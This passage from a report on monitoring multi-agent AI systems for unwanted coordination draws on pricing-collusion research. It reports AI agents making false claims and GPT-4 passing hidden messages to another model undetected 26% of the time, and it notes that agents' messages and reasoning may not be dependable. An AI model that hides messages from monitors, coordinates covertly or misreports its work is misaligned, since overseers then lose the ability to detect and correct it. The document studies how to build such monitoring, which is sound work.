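This supports their explanation much better than the logs alone could. The first row is just as important for a monitor, because nearly half of the failures disappeared when rerun without any change. An operator who appointed a lead agent and reran the failures might easily have credited the lead with a large improvement.

Outside pricing, researchers have shown that controlled changes can test an explanation and that some learning agents depend heavily on their training partners. The idea that rematching would expose unwanted coordination between language-model agents is still only an inference. None of these experiments was designed to look for such coordination, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend their tests only for pricing systems.

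### A monitor needs to know what independent behaviour looks like

Without a benchmark, a monitor can easily mistake ordinary behaviour for coordination. For example, the recovery of pricing agents after a price cut looked like stronger evidence of coordination before researchers ran the same test on random tables.

Researchers can calculate benchmarks for some tasks outside pricing. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues checked combinations of jobs to find the most valuable set that fitted within the limits. The sepsis program had no single correct answer, so Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams with both an ordinary single agent and one given two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. Some of the teams had received similar instructions, and without the second comparison, they might have looked better only because of those instructions.

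Before using a single agent as the standard for a group, monitors have to decide whether they want the agents to act as one. The standard is useful for a team with one shared task, but it doesn't show how independent agents would behave. It would be the wrong standard for pricing, because a single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price.

Another approach is to test for coordination statistically. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a guessing task in which they learned only whether the group's combined guess was too high or too low. Riedl measured how well the guesses of several agents together predicted their group's later results, then repeated the calculation on shuffled data. A value well above the shuffled ones suggests coordination. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*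 (2026) argues that researchers need tests of this kind before they describe a group as more than the sum of its parts.

The main difficulty is that agents built on the same model are not independent to begin with. Suppose two copies each overlook a safety problem in 10% of tasks. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would overlook it in 1% of tasks, but if the same tasks confuse both copies, both will overlook it in 10%. A monitor who expected 1% would suspect coordination between agents that had never exchanged a message. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents' decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through communication.

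A better benchmark might be to run the same copies on the same inputs with no contact between them, which an operator could do fairly easily. This would keep the similarity that comes from the shared model and remove anything that depends on the agents interacting. It extends the pricing controls, though, and these studies don't test whether it would catch agents that coordinate.

### Where the analogy weakens

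A price is a single number, and in the standard market anyone can compute the competitive price. Most agent work produces something like a report or a program, with no agreed measure of how good it should be. Researchers often have another language model grade it. Shen and colleagues checked their ethics grader against human ratings of 74 proposals and found a correlation of 0.57, which is useful for comparing averages but not for judging one proposal. Paliskara and colleagues scored outcomes mechanically but did not check the model that judged whether agents had made false claims.

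The first inference assumes that someone can see the bad outcome, which is less certain outside pricing. In the news recommender task, at least one agent noticed the misinformation in only about 7% of ordinary team runs, and in none of those that used Mythos Preview. The researchers could measure the misinformation because every article already had a label. An operator without labels might never discover the problem. Much of the best evidence outside pricing comes from tasks that researchers designed to be easy to score, so it may make monitoring look easier than it is.

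A monitor can query a pricing agent in all 225 situations of the standard market, but nobody can list every message that a language-model agent might receive. Messages between agents provide more evidence than a price record does, but like the agents' written reasoning, they may not be dependable. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time.

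In other ways, monitoring is much easier for a company that runs every agent in a group. It can record everything each agent receives and sends, stop the group partway through a task, replace one agent, and run the task again. A competition authority can't do this with agents that belong to rival firms, and it could hardly pause a market to run a test. A company can also appoint a safety lead or block an action until an agent has read its messages, without proving that anyone broke a law.

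These tests can take a lot of compute. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, and a company would need many repetitions to measure a rare failure. If the company screened its ordinary logs for rare failures instead, it would face the same base-rate problem as an authority that screens markets.

The company's advantage disappears when the agents belong to different users or firms. Each operator then has only its own logs, much like a seller in a market, and perhaps nobody has the authority to appoint a lead. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may need to test their agents together before the agents interact in the real world. They expect commercial secrecy to hinder such tests and think governments could help arrange them.
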